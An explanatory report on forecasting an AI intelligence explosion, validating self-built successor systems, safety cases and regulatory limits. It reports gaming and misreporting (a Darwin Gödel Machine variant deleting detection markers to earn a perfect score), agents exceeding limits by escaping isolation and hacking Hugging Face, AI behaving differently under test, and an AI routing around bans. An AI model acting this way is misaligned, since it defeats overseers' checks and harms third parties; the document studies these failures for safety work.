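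The collection has weaknesses. It includes only predictions that people chose to publish, and someone who expects human-level AI in 300 years has little reason to say so. A prediction made in 1980 could have failed by 2012 only if it named a date within 32 years, so the failed predictions were bound to be short-range. Experts and non-experts may have agreed because the non-experts were repeating what they had read. The study gives good reason to distrust confident dates from experts in that period, but it doesn't show that forecasters always predict AI twenty years ahead.

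### Forecasts since 2022

Recent forecasters, by contrast, have often underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Among other things, they predicted how AI would perform on particular tests by 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to progress as fast as what then happened.

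| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4 per cent | 9.3 per cent |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25 per cent | 7.2 per cent |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5 per cent | 20.1 per cent |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6 per cent | 2.3 per cent |

On average, the experts gave the four results a probability of about 25 per cent, and the superforecasters about 10 per cent. The same advances in language models improved all four results, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four. The superforecasters, who did worse, tend to expect things to change slowly, which works well for most questions about politics and economics.

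The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, made the opposite mistake and predicted faster progress than occurred. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI systems start 2027 doing research tasks under human direction and improve themselves far beyond human ability by the end of the year. In early 2026 the group graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted. For example, it had expected a score of 85 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, but the best system scored just under 75.

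If events continue at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, an event it places in October 2027 would happen in early 2029. That is a modest error for such a bold forecast. However, the writers graded their own work, and they could grade only the part of the scenario in which people still did most of the research. Events in 2025 could not test the scenario's most important claim, that progress speeds up sharply once AI takes over the research.

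Forecasts have also changed a lot before anyone could check their accuracy. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus predict when the first general AI system will be announced. At the start of 2022, their median date was in the 2050s. By the end of 2024 it was 2031, and by early 2026 it had moved later, to about 2033. Forecasts should change with new evidence, but a shift of two decades in three years suggests the first date contained little information.

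### Errors about effects

A forecaster can be right about what machines will be able to do and wrong about the results. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than radiologists could. AI systems did become very good at finding particular diseases in scans, but the United States now has more radiologists than in 2016. Besides reading scans, radiologists talk to other doctors and decide which scans to take. Hospitals also need someone to take legal responsibility, and demand for scans has grown.

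The superforecasters underestimated AI's test scores, while Hinton overestimated its effect on jobs. Two cases don't establish a general rule, but they show why a forecaster shouldn't correct all her predictions in the same direction. If she has been too cautious about test scores, she should expect higher scores, but not automatically faster change in hospitals or even in AI research, where systems with better scores may still be unable to do the hardest part of the work.

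### What forecasters expect, and of what

Current forecasts differ partly because they are about different events. Metaculus's question about general AI requires a system that can pass a long conversation test, answer exam questions, write programs and assemble a model car. An AI could do all of a company's software research without being able to build the car, so an intelligence explosion might begin before the Metaculus question resolves.

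The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will be able to do all the coding at a leading AI company. When it revised its model in December 2025, it moved the date about three years later, mainly because it now expected AI to speed up research less before full automation. AI could reach this level of coding ability well before an intelligence explosion, since a company also needs good ideas and computing power.

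The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a panel of experts. In late 2025 it described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030. In the rapid one, AI compresses years of research into days or weeks. The institute asked what share of panellists would, in 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the best description, and the median answer was 23 per cent. This does not mean the scenario has a 23 per cent chance of happening, because if 23 per cent of panellists chose it, the other 77 per cent would think it had not happened.

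Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people, and the interviews give reasons instead of dates. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing better AI, faster each time, until the process needs no human intervention. Their definition of automated AI research was much weaker, requiring only that AI systems contribute meaningfully to developing leading models.

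Only two people clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Twenty called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks, and sixteen were sceptical of explosive growth on technical grounds. At least eleven must have held both views. The two are compatible because many thought automation would make other dangers arrive sooner, which could happen without an explosion. Eleven people mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data.

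Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles, such as getting AI to come up with new ideas and judge which are good. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections proved false. Academics could recall decades of broken promises, and sceptics pointed out that companies gain from impressing investors. People who believe in rapid progress may also be more likely to join these companies, which would partly explain their researchers' confidence.

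The counts are only a rough guide, because Field and colleagues did not choose interviewees at random, used the AI system Claude to classify some answers, and had one person develop the other categories alone. A few interviewees made testable predictions. One company researcher assumed that the length of task AI can handle would double every four months and guessed that it would reach 40 hours after five more doublings, which implies a date of spring 2027. A doctoral student expected AI to find substantially more efficient ways of training models within a year or two.

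### The outside view

Nobody can check a forecasting method against earlier intelligence explosions, because there have been none. One alternative is to take the outside view, comparing an intelligence explosion with a class of past events and ignoring most of its details. Hanson does this with changes in the growth rate of the world economy. He estimates that the economy doubled about every 225,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years after they took up farming, and every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution.

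The first change made growth about 250 times faster, and the second about 60 times faster. A third change of similar size would make the economy double every three weeks to three months. This calculation doesn't require a theory of AI or an estimate of the returns parameter.

Hanson's argument relies on only two examples, and on the choice to compare AI with farming and industry. Someone who compared AI with electricity or the computer, which changed the economy without multiplying its growth rate by anything like 60, would predict a much smaller effect. The outside view gives no way to tell which comparison is right. Hanson's defenders can reply that his examples still answer the common argument that growth will stay steady because it has been steady for a long time, since a farmer could have argued the same in 1600, before industry sped up growth.

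Population history shows how badly either assumption can fail. According to Birchenall, an observer in 200 BCE who extended the trend since the start of farming would have predicted today's population by the year 1000, but growth slowed. Yakovenko finds that an observer in 1700 who extended the curve of the previous eleven thousand years would have predicted about 0.8 billion people today. That is a tenth of the true number, because growth sped up after 1700.

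### The inside view

A forecaster who takes the inside view works from the causes of the particular event. Genewein and colleagues do this for effective computing power, which combines the number and quality of chips with the efficiency of the software. Each year, the chip performance that a given amount of money buys grows about 1.5-fold, spending on chips grows 2.5-fold, and software becomes about three times as efficient. Multiplying these gives about 11, which they round down to a tenfold increase each year, or ten-billion-fold over a decade if the trends continue.

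This method shows what would have to change for the forecast to fail. If spending stopped growing, for example, the yearly factor would fall from about 11 to 4.5. But a forecaster can include only the causes she has thought of. Von Foerster and his students had a plausible mechanism and a curve that fitted two thousand years of data to within about 7 per cent. Their equation failed because it left out how many children people would want.

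A modeller can reply that the missing cause in that case does not apply to AI. Alexander (2019) argues in *1960* that the earlier acceleration depended on a loop in which more people produced more technology, which supported more people. The loop broke when richer people stopped having larger families. AI might restore it by letting people turn money directly into researchers, since a company that earned more could buy more chips and run more AI researchers on them.

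This answers the comparison with population but not the general worry, because the AI loop also has a link that depends on choice. Companies and governments decide how many chips to buy and what to use them for. A government that feared an explosion could restrict AI research, much as von Foerster hoped people would limit births.

Small errors also grow quickly in such models. If effective computing power grows fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it will be about a thousand times lower after ten years. Genewein and colleagues warn that when growth is exponential or faster, uncertainty can become so large that a mean or median forecast is of little use for decisions.

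## How does unpredictability raise the burden of validating a change?

Even if nobody can forecast an intelligence explosion, an AI company still has to decide whether to rely on each new system that its machines help to build. Before relying on a system, the company needs evidence that it does what it should. Validation means gathering this evidence, and it is easiest when engineers can foresee everything the system will do. For example, a traffic engineer who changes the timing of the lights at a junction can list every combination the new program will show and check that crossing streams of cars never have a green light at the same time.

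Nobody can list everything that a successor more capable than they are might do. Approval therefore has to rest on a proof that covers all its possible actions, tests of its behavior so far, or trust in the person or machine proposing it.

### A machine that proves each change

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Initially, one part of the program does its job and another, the proof searcher, looks for better code. The program's axioms describe the hardware, the initial code, what its makers know about the environment, and a utility function that scores future success. The searcher tries pairs of new programs and proofs. When it proves that switching to a new program immediately would bring higher utility than leaving the code alone, the machine switches. The new program may replace any of the code, including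 the proof searcher.

A machine that leaves its code alone keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later. The proof has to account for this, so it also shows that waiting would be no better. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the utility function.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine must pass up every improvement it can't prove is useful. Kurt Gödel, the logician it is named after, showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A real machine will also miss proofs that take too long to find. Schmidhuber thinks this should not worry us, because people can't do much without a proof either, but people routinely adopt useful changes without one. For example, doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain.

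A more serious difficulty is that, to prove a new language model would do better research, a machine would need axioms that describe research exactly enough to deduce the result. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) points out that the axioms can include probabilities, so chance events are no obstacle in principle. In practice, it is hard to obtain a suitable model and proof for a complex system that learns.

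### Löb's obstacle

Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule, also in T, but finds proofs much faster. The agent cannot foresee the successor's actions, so it needs an argument that covers them all. It can confirm from the successor's code that the successor takes only actions that T proves safe. If the agent could also establish that whatever T proves is true, it could conclude that everything the successor does will be safe.

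T cannot supply that extra step. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that if T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true", T can also prove P. His proof uses a self-referring sentence, S, much as the proof about the halting problem uses a self-referring program. S is equivalent to "if T proves S, then P is true".

1. Suppose T can prove that if T proves P, then P is true.
2. If T proves S, it can also prove P, because it can confirm that it has proved S and then apply S. T can follow this reasoning itself.
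3. From lines 1 and 2, T can prove that if T proves S, then P is true. That statement is equivalent to S, so T has proved S.
4. T can confirm that it has proved S. Applying S then gives a proof of P.

Let P be the statement that a particular action is safe. To trust its successor in general, the agent would have to prove, for every possible action, that if T proves the action safe, then it is safe. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones. The agent can still prove individual actions safe, but it can't foresee which actions it would need to consider.

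Arbital calls the general problem Vingean reflection, which it defines as reasoning about a mind, particularly one like your own, without being able to predict its exact outputs. This is harder than checking ordinary software. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) compares a military drone with an AI general that has to run a whole war. Existing methods could ensure that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but the general would need the freedom to devise strategies that its makers had not thought of. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) presents reliable reasoning about future versions of an AI system as one part of making an intelligence explosion serve human interests.

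### Partial ways round it

One remedy is to give the first agent stronger axioms, from which it can prove that its successor's weaker system is sound. Each successor must then build one with still weaker axioms. If the first agent's axioms are strong enough to be weakened a hundred times, the chain ends after a hundred generations. Each machine can also prove less than its maker could, although an intelligence explosion is supposed to make each generation more capable.

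The agent could instead forbid the successor to act. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers reducing the successor to a theorem-proving assistant. The assistant finds a proof that an action is safe, and the original agent checks the proof and acts. Löb's theorem is not an obstacle, because the agent has its own proof that the action is safe. But the agent has to check every action, so the successor, though faster, can have effects only as quickly as the agent can check.

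Other researchers change the logic the agent uses. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent can form sentences about its own reasoning, and proposes two logics that avoid the inconsistency.

An agent might also settle for high probability instead of proof. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or refute them. The paper treats the probabilities as market prices and requires that no quickly computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from them at limited risk. An algorithm that meets this condition learns to trust its later beliefs more than its present ones. Roughly, if it learned that it would later give a statement at least a 90 per cent chance, it would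 give it about that chance now. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that the algorithm avoids paradox partly because it has only limited-precision access to its later beliefs.

Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm impractical. It uses resources inefficiently, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. Its guarantee about trust also covers only the same algorithm run for longer, which is much weaker than a guarantee that a new design can be trusted.

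A property "tiles" if an agent that has it is not motivated to change it, so that the property repeats from one version of the agent to the next like a pattern of tiles. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches proofs of tiling for agents that maximize expected utility. The simplest result covers an agent that settles its response to every possible observation in one calculation. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because such an agent never has to rely on a later self's judgement. Their first result for an agent that decides one thing at a time assumes that the agent has no trouble coordinating with itself, which they concede amounts to assuming that it believes its own decisions are good.

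Even a fully satisfying theorem of this kind would show only that an agent keeps its existing properties, including any wrong goals its makers gave it.

### Scores instead of proofs

Zhang and colleagues observe that builders of practical self-improving systems have given up on proof and rely on test scores and statistics. The best-known example is the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025, a coding agent that edits its own code. It keeps an archive of the versions it has made and, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), explores many lines of descent from that archive in parallel. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the agent's score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench, a software-repair test, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

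A greedy variant, which always built on the best version so far, reached only 39.7 per cent on SWE-bench. This is probably because some of the best agents descended from mediocre ones, which a rule that keeps only improvements would discard. Researchers can be cautious and still keep a weak version for further experiments, as long as nobody relies on it for real work.

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) also reports cheating in a case study on hallucination. The researchers tried to stop agents from claiming to have run tests they had never run, and used special markers in the agents' logs to detect these false claims. One modified version removed the markers, so the detector found nothing wrong and gave it a perfect score.

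A score can also rise by luck. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) let AI agents revise their own prompts, memory and tools, and accepted a revision whenever it beat the current version on a set of validation tasks. On average across three benchmarks and two language models, 45.59 per cent of the accepted revisions were really no better than the versions they replaced.

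Gao and colleagues then tried a stricter rule, which works like a series of bets on the new version. The gambler's stake starts at 1. After each task that both the old and new versions attempt, it grows if the new version did better and shrinks if it did worse. If the new version is no better, the bets don't favour the gambler, so a rule that accepts the change only when the stake reaches 100 has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever accepting it.

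With a strict rule of this type, only 2.78 per cent of accepted revisions were no better than the versions they replaced. The largest drop in performance shrank, on average, from about 5 percentage points to 0.05. Agents under the strict rule finished an average of 24.84 points above their starting scores, a slightly larger gain than under any of the alternatives, so caution did not slow improvement in these tests.

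Errors add up over a long chain of changes, so Wu and colleagues limit the chance of error for the whole chain rather than only for each test. If the limit is 5 per cent, they allow the kth attempt an error chance of 5 per cent divided by k(k + 1). This gives 2.5 per cent for the first attempt, 0.83 for the second and 0.42 for the third. The total, which includes failed attempts, never exceeds 5 per cent, so the chance of ever adopting a change that is no improvement is at most 5 per cent, however many attempts are made.

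One experiment tested rules for deciding when to adopt a change, using a program that calculates areas under curves with one of seven settings. In 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each, a rule that adopted any setting that looked better on eight sample tasks made at least one worthless or harmful change in 76.5 per cent of the runs.

These guarantees have conditions that may fail in an intelligence explosion. One is that the system can't alter the tests, the data or the record of the budget. The Darwin Gödel Machine made this kind of change when it removed the markers. Wu and colleagues accept that any change to the tests needs a separate justification, but people would have to change the tests repeatedly because machines that improve quickly would soon outgrow them.

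The validation tasks also become less informative with reuse. If an agent learns which tasks its last revision failed, it can tailor the next revision to those tasks without getting better at anything else. Gao and colleagues require stronger evidence when tasks are reused, but someone has to choose how much stronger, and the guarantee holds only if the increase is large enough.

A third problem arises when a rule tolerates small losses to let more good changes through. If it allows a loss of up to one point each time, thirty accepted changes could add up to a loss of nearly thirty points. Wu and colleagues note that researchers who study updates to medical prediction models call this gradual decline "bio-creep".

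### What the evidence costs

Small improvements take far more evidence to confirm than large ones. Wu and colleagues give a formula for a sufficient number of comparisons for a simple test. The table shows the results for a 5 per cent budget and a 90 per cent chance of recognizing a real improvement.

| True improvement in the score | Comparisons on the first attempt | Comparisons on the hundredth attempt |
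|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 2,400 | 5,000 |
| 1 point | 236,000 | 503,000 |

When many attempts share the budget, the hundredth needs only about twice as many comparisons as the first. But confirming an improvement one-tenth as large takes a hundred times as many. If a company split a large improvement into ten equal steps and confirmed each one, it would need about a thousand times as many comparisons in total as it would to confirm the large improvement all at once.

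It is harder to rule out rare disasters than to raise an average score. Suppose that each system in a chain builds the next one and has a 1 per cent chance of spoiling it with a fault that nobody notices. Over 100 generations, the chance of at least one such fault is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 per cent. To keep that chance to 1 per cent, the company would have to reduce each system's chance to about 0.01 per cent.

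The company could try to show this by having each system rehearse the job many times. A system that fails once in 10,000 attempts has a 5 per cent chance of getting through about 30,000 independent rehearsals without a failure. The company therefore needs some 30,000 failure-free trials to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 0.01 per cent. It must repeat them for every generation, for a total of three million. Many good systems would not pass. One that failed only once in 20,000 attempts, making it twice as reliable as necessary, would still have a 78 per cent chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials.

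Many small improvements make the timing of an explosion easier to forecast than a few large ones do, but they make validation harder. Software becomes 512 times better after nine doublings or after 627 improvements of 1 per cent. To keep the total risk at 1 per cent, each of the nine systems would need about 2,700 failure-free trials, while each of the 627 would need about 188,000. A company could let many small changes accumulate and validate them together, but unvalidated systems would be doing the research in the meantime.

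### Tests made for the previous system

Even 30,000 successful trials are evidence only about conditions like those in the trials. Suppose one real job in a hundred is of a kind the company did not test, and the system fails at 5 per cent of these. Then, although it passed every trial, its overall failure rate is at least 0.05 per cent, five times the limit.

People design tests around what they think could go wrong, and much of their experience comes from earlier systems. A company might test a chatbot for false or abusive answers. If the successor can also operate a computer, it can delete files or spend money, and good behavior in conversation is no evidence that it will do either safely. A successor might also be able to tell a test from real use and behave differently in the two, which more trials of the same kind would not reveal.

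A design can depend on features of its surroundings that the tests never vary. Soares and Fallenstein describe a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an automated search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The search produced a circuit that used the tracks on its board as a makeshift radio, which picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. The circuit passed its test because there were computers in the room. Someone who knew how it worked would have known to test it away from computers, but a tester who assumed it was an ordinary oscillator would have had no reason to.

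### When checking is easier than finding

If people can't test a successor thoroughly, they might rely on the machine that proposes it, provided they can check its work. Some kinds of work are much easier to check than to do. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2^67 − 1 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. He said finding these factors took him three years of Sundays, but anyone can confirm the answer by hand in a few minutes without trusting Cole.

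If a mathematical proof is written in the language Lean, a computer can check every step, so a reader can rely on the theorem even if she knows nothing about the model that proved it. According to Li and colleagues, many, but not all, of OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts came with Lean proofs. The maintainers warned that results without them might contain errors. They withdrew three manuscripts after a day. That is 0.4 per cent of the total, but it is not a reliable estimate of the error rate, because mathematicians could hardly have read all the others by then.

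People still have to check that a theorem answers the question they care about. In September 2026 OpenAI reported a machine-generated argument, with a Lean version, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It concludes that a singularity can form in a fluid subject to a smooth external force. The Clay Mathematics Institute described its problem about these equations as apparently settled, but said its evaluation would take time. Li and colleagues stress that the argument does not settle what happens in a fluid with no external force. Lean can confirm that the proof is valid, but a person who understands the problem has to judge whether the force matters.

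Most AI research has no equivalent of Lean, which checks mathematical proofs automatically. If a machine claims to have found a training method that halves the cost of a model, a sceptic may have to train the model again to find out. Safety claims are harder to check. No single example can establish that a successor never deceives its users, though one failure would refute it. A proposer that wanted to hide a fault would also put it where people were unlikely to look, so statistics that assume random trials would no longer apply.

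A company could ask one of its AI systems to validate a change. Soares and Fallenstein argue that people cannot safely delegate any AI problem to a highly intelligent agent that has a reason to deceive them. They are more optimistic about a machine without such a reason, because research by early systems could help make later ones safer if people had enough grounds to trust it. The difficulty is then validating the first system people trust. They have the best chance of validating that one because it is the least capable.

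A machine's good record is some reason to trust it. If independent experts examine 500 randomly chosen changes by one machine and find no faults, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.6 per cent of its changes are faulty. But in an intelligence explosion, a successor would soon take over that machine's work, and people would have to decide how much the old record counted as evidence about the new system.

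### Validation takes time

Validation adds to the generation time. If a company spends a month validating every system before using it for research, no generation can take less than a month, however fast the research becomes. Ord's theorem implies that growth then stays finite at every date.

Validation can also leave a company far behind a less careful rival. Suppose two companies follow the earlier example, in which the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months and the ninth about 16 days. One company uses each new system immediately and completes nine doublings in 17.3 months. The other spends an extra month validating each system, so by then it has completed only four doublings, and its rival's software is 32 times better.

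The temptation to skip validation grows as research speeds up. Validation takes up 18 per cent of the careful company's first generation and about two-thirds of its ninth. The managers could save most of that time by starting on the next system while they validate the present one, but then an unapproved system would be helping to design its successor. If it failed validation, they would have to discard the new design just when they were most anxious about their rival.

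AI systems could speed up some of the validation work. A company with 1,000 computers can run 30,000 one-hour trials in 30 hours. But learning how a system behaves over six months of continuous use takes six months, unless people trust a simulation.

A company might try to keep up by devoting a fixed share of its AI labour to oversight. Li and colleagues model a race between oversight and capability and find that whether oversight keeps pace in the long run usually depends on how strongly each responds to additional effort, not on the size of this share. The share affects the long-run outcome only in the borderline case where the two are evenly matched. A larger share could still provide useful time at the start, but if oversight responds too weakly, it will eventually fall behind even if the company devotes half its AI labour to it.

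### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. British regulators have required them for offshore oil and gas installations since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to make the argument, so the regulator can refuse permission without proving there is a danger.

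A company might argue that its AI system cannot cause a certain kind of harm, would not try to, or would be stopped by other safeguards. It could support these claims with test results, proofs about parts of the software and reports from outside experts. If the company had to make this case before it could continue training, it would have to stop when nobody knew what the next system would do, and wait until someone had better evidence. Without the requirement, this lack of knowledge would not be a reason to stop.

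The main objection is that a safety case may show only that the company has dealt with the risks it knows about. The Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft, but in 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the safety case had missed the danger from fuel and hot pipes, and that many of those who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for thirty years. Unlike the Nimrod, an AI successor might have no record, and it could fail in unprecedented ways.

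Unpredictability weakens a safety case based on what a system can reach less than one based on what it is likely to try. If a successor runs on a computer with no outside connections, the first kind of case covers even plans that nobody has thought of. But it depends on a complete list of the connections, and a search can find one that nobody listed, as it did in Bird and Layzell's experiment when it turned a circuit board into a radio.

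## Which limits can be set before anyone knows what they must stop?

A company can write a safety case once it has a system to examine. Rules for a whole intelligence explosion have to be written earlier because, as Chan and colleagues warn, progress during the explosion would outpace normal policymaking. The people who write them will not know what AI systems will be able to do or which of the systems' actions will be harmful. Some kinds of rule can be written with much less of this knowledge than others.

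| Kind of limit | Example | What the rule's author has to foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on named actions | An AI system may not transfer money | Every harmful action |
| Required result | No system may cause a death | Which results matter, and how to recognize them in time |
| Capability threshold | Stronger safeguards once a system can do a researcher's job | Which ability comes before the danger, and how to test for it |
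| Cap on speed or resources | At most one new system every three months | Roughly how fast is too fast |
| Pause pending review | No use of a new system until outsiders approve it | Who will be able to judge the system |

Setting a cap on speed takes little foresight. For example, a speed limit of 20 miles an hour makes car crashes less deadly whether the cause is a burst tyre, a drunk driver or a dog in the road.

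A rule that requires a result also covers actions nobody thought of, but inspectors have to be able to observe that result. They can count deaths, though only afterwards, and they would struggle to decide whether people were "still in control" of an AI company. A capability threshold depends on a guess about which ability to watch. An AI system's abilities are uneven, so it could become dangerously persuasive while its research skills were still below the threshold. A pause lets people decide later, when they know more, but it helps only if the reviewers can recognize a danger.

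### The nearest option not on the list

A list of banned actions works badly against a machine that is good at search. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes an AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it organizes files and tells jokes. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, so the programmers penalize that. It turns to cocaine, and when they penalize every prohibited drug, it plans to invent a new one. When they stop it from administering drugs at all, it considers building a separate machine to do so, then paying people to do it, then advertising heroin to the public. The programmers block each plan, and the AI goes back to harmless favours. Later, when it is too capable for them to edit, it finds that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

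Each ban rules out the AI's best plan but leaves the goal that made the plan attractive. The next-best plan is often very similar, because it works for the same reason. Good behaviour after a ban shows only that the AI has not yet found a way round it.

This problem arises only when a system searches for whatever serves its goal, people can't list all the alternatives it might find, and they can't state exactly what they want. In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square is safe because anyone can check that none of the other eight squares would serve the same purpose. Chess is too complicated for such a check, but programmers can define checkmate exactly, so they don't need an endless series of bans to make a program aim for it.

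People also look for the nearest legal option. When the British government banned a recreational drug, chemists would alter the molecule slightly and shops would sell the new version as a "legal high". In 2016 Parliament stopped relying on lists alone and banned the supply of any psychoactive substance, with exemptions such as alcohol, tobacco and caffeine.

Arbital recommends a similar change for AI, letting a system do only what people have approved. A list of approved actions fails more safely than a list of banned ones, because it forbids any action nobody thought of. But it also excludes good ideas nobody thought of, which are a large part of the reason for building a very capable machine. Approved actions can also be broad. A system allowed to send emails can use them to ask for help, spread lies or hire someone.

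A commenter on the entry objects that sensible developers won't build a design that pursues an explicit goal with added penalties, because it so clearly wouldn't work. This may be true of the final design, but developers do work this way on smaller problems. The researchers who searched for solar structures, for example, kept adding rules as new kinds of impossible designs turned up.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) argues for restricting what a system may do and what it can find out, rather than how intelligent it is. In the paper's simulation, agents look for useful discoveries by testing ideas. A more intelligent agent chooses better ideas to test, but it can't run each test any faster. In a purely digital setting, a highly intelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When ten steps also required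 a slow authorization, it finished only 2.8 times as fast.

Waiting for approvals slows a faster agent proportionally more, because its own work takes less time. Suppose one agent needs one day to do a task and another needs nine. If both also have to wait ten days for approvals, they finish after 11 and 19 days, so the first agent's advantage shrinks from ninefold to less than twofold.

This is an argument for compulsory waits only if the agent can't avoid them. Luuk accepts that his measures cannot stop a system that gets round them before people respond, which is most likely in digital settings with no separate physical barrier. A failure of this kind happened in July 2026, when OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents a test of hacking skills that they were meant to complete in isolation. According to Chan and colleagues, agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained unauthorized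 internet access and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Caps on speed and resources

Ord lists possible restrictions on recursive self-improvement, including limits on how much capability may rise each month, enforced pauses at certain levels, and bans on particular approaches. Governments could also cap computing power, which an inspector can check by counting chips or measuring electricity use, without understanding anything about the model.

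A fixed cap on computing power becomes weaker as software improves. If software quality doubles nine times, the same chips do 512 times as much useful work. The cap would still work if a shortage of chips for experiments held back software research. But the evidence on that bottleneck is mixed, so a government could not rely on this cap alone.

A compulsory wait between generations doesn't have this weakness, because better software cannot shorten it. If a company has to wait 60 days before a new system may help build the next, it can complete at most six generations a year, and by Ord's theorem growth stays finite at every date. But the wait limits only the number of steps, not their size. Six generations could make the software 64 times better if each one doubles its performance, or a million times better if each one improves it tenfold. To limit the size of each step as well, regulators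 would need a reliable measure of capability, which is much harder to measure than time.

Someone also has to decide what the speed limit should be. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up both attack and defence in computer security, but that defences in other areas depend on slower physical work. AI might help design a virus and a vaccine equally quickly, but the virus then spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each patient. This suggests basing the limit on the slowest important defence. Regulators could estimate how long it takes to make and distribute a vaccine without knowing which virus would appear.

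### Tying a limit to the pace of progress

Governments also need to know when to begin a response. For a 95 per cent chance of being ready in time, a response can take at most about 2.1 times the current doubling time. The 5.6-month limit that Li and colleagues give for a twelve-month response follows from this rule.

| Time the response takes | Shortest doubling time at which it can safely start | Pace of progress then, compared with the start of the example |
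|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 5.6 months | 0.8 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 months | 1.6 times |
| 3 months | 1.4 months | 3.2 times |
| 1 month | 14 days | 9.7 times |

A rule tied to a calendar date would work much worse than one tied to the doubling time, which starts the response earlier in fast runs and later in slow ones. In this example, where each improvement doubles the quality of the software, the model has a 14 per cent chance of reaching infinity within a year. A response scheduled to begin after twelve months would come too late about one time in seven. In a slow run, it might begin more than a year before anyone needed it.

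The right trigger still depends on the returns parameter r. If we ignore random timing, the time left in the growth equation is the current doubling time divided by 0.69ε. With r at 1.1, that is about 14 doubling times, so a twelve-month response could wait until software was doubling in less than a month. With r at 2.09, near the top of the published range, it is 1.3 doubling times, so the response would have to start while doubling still took about nine months. Software has recently been doubling in about 7.6 months, so at this higher r, a twelve-month response that began on the day AI took over the research would be too late. Planners who don't know r can set the trigger for the fast case and accept more false alarms, or find a way to respond faster.

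AI companies have adopted thresholds based on the pace of progress. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats self-improvement as critical if a model produces a generational advance in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Anthropic's policy sets the threshold at a twofold speed-up, or two years of progress in one.

In the growth equation, the time left is inversely proportional to the current growth rate. A threshold set at twice the starting rate is therefore reached with half the original time left, and one set at five times the starting rate with a fifth left. If the whole process takes 16.7 months, these thresholds give 8.3 and 3.3 months' warning. A company that waited three months after the fivefold threshold to confirm that the speed-up was lasting would have about ten days left.

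The real position is less extreme because the companies compare progress with an earlier, probably slower period, which would trigger both thresholds sooner. The arrival of a superhuman research agent would also trigger OpenAI's threshold, without months of confirmation. But requiring a speed-up to persist for months is a poor fit for an explosion, because the faster progress gets, the more of the remaining time those months take up.

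### Moving AI labour to oversight

A limit can also cover what a company's AI systems work on. Li and colleagues ask what happens if some of the AI labour moves from making systems more capable to other work, such as overseeing them. They use the growth equation with its central estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01.

If a fixed share θ of the labour moves, growth still reaches infinity, but the time this takes is multiplied by (1 − θ)^(−λ). Moving half the labour extends the time from 16.7 months to about 44, and moving 90 per cent extends it to about 35 years. The delay could therefore be long enough to matter a great deal. These figures depend on a high and doubtful value of λ. If λ were 0.7, moving half the labour would multiply the time by only 1.6.

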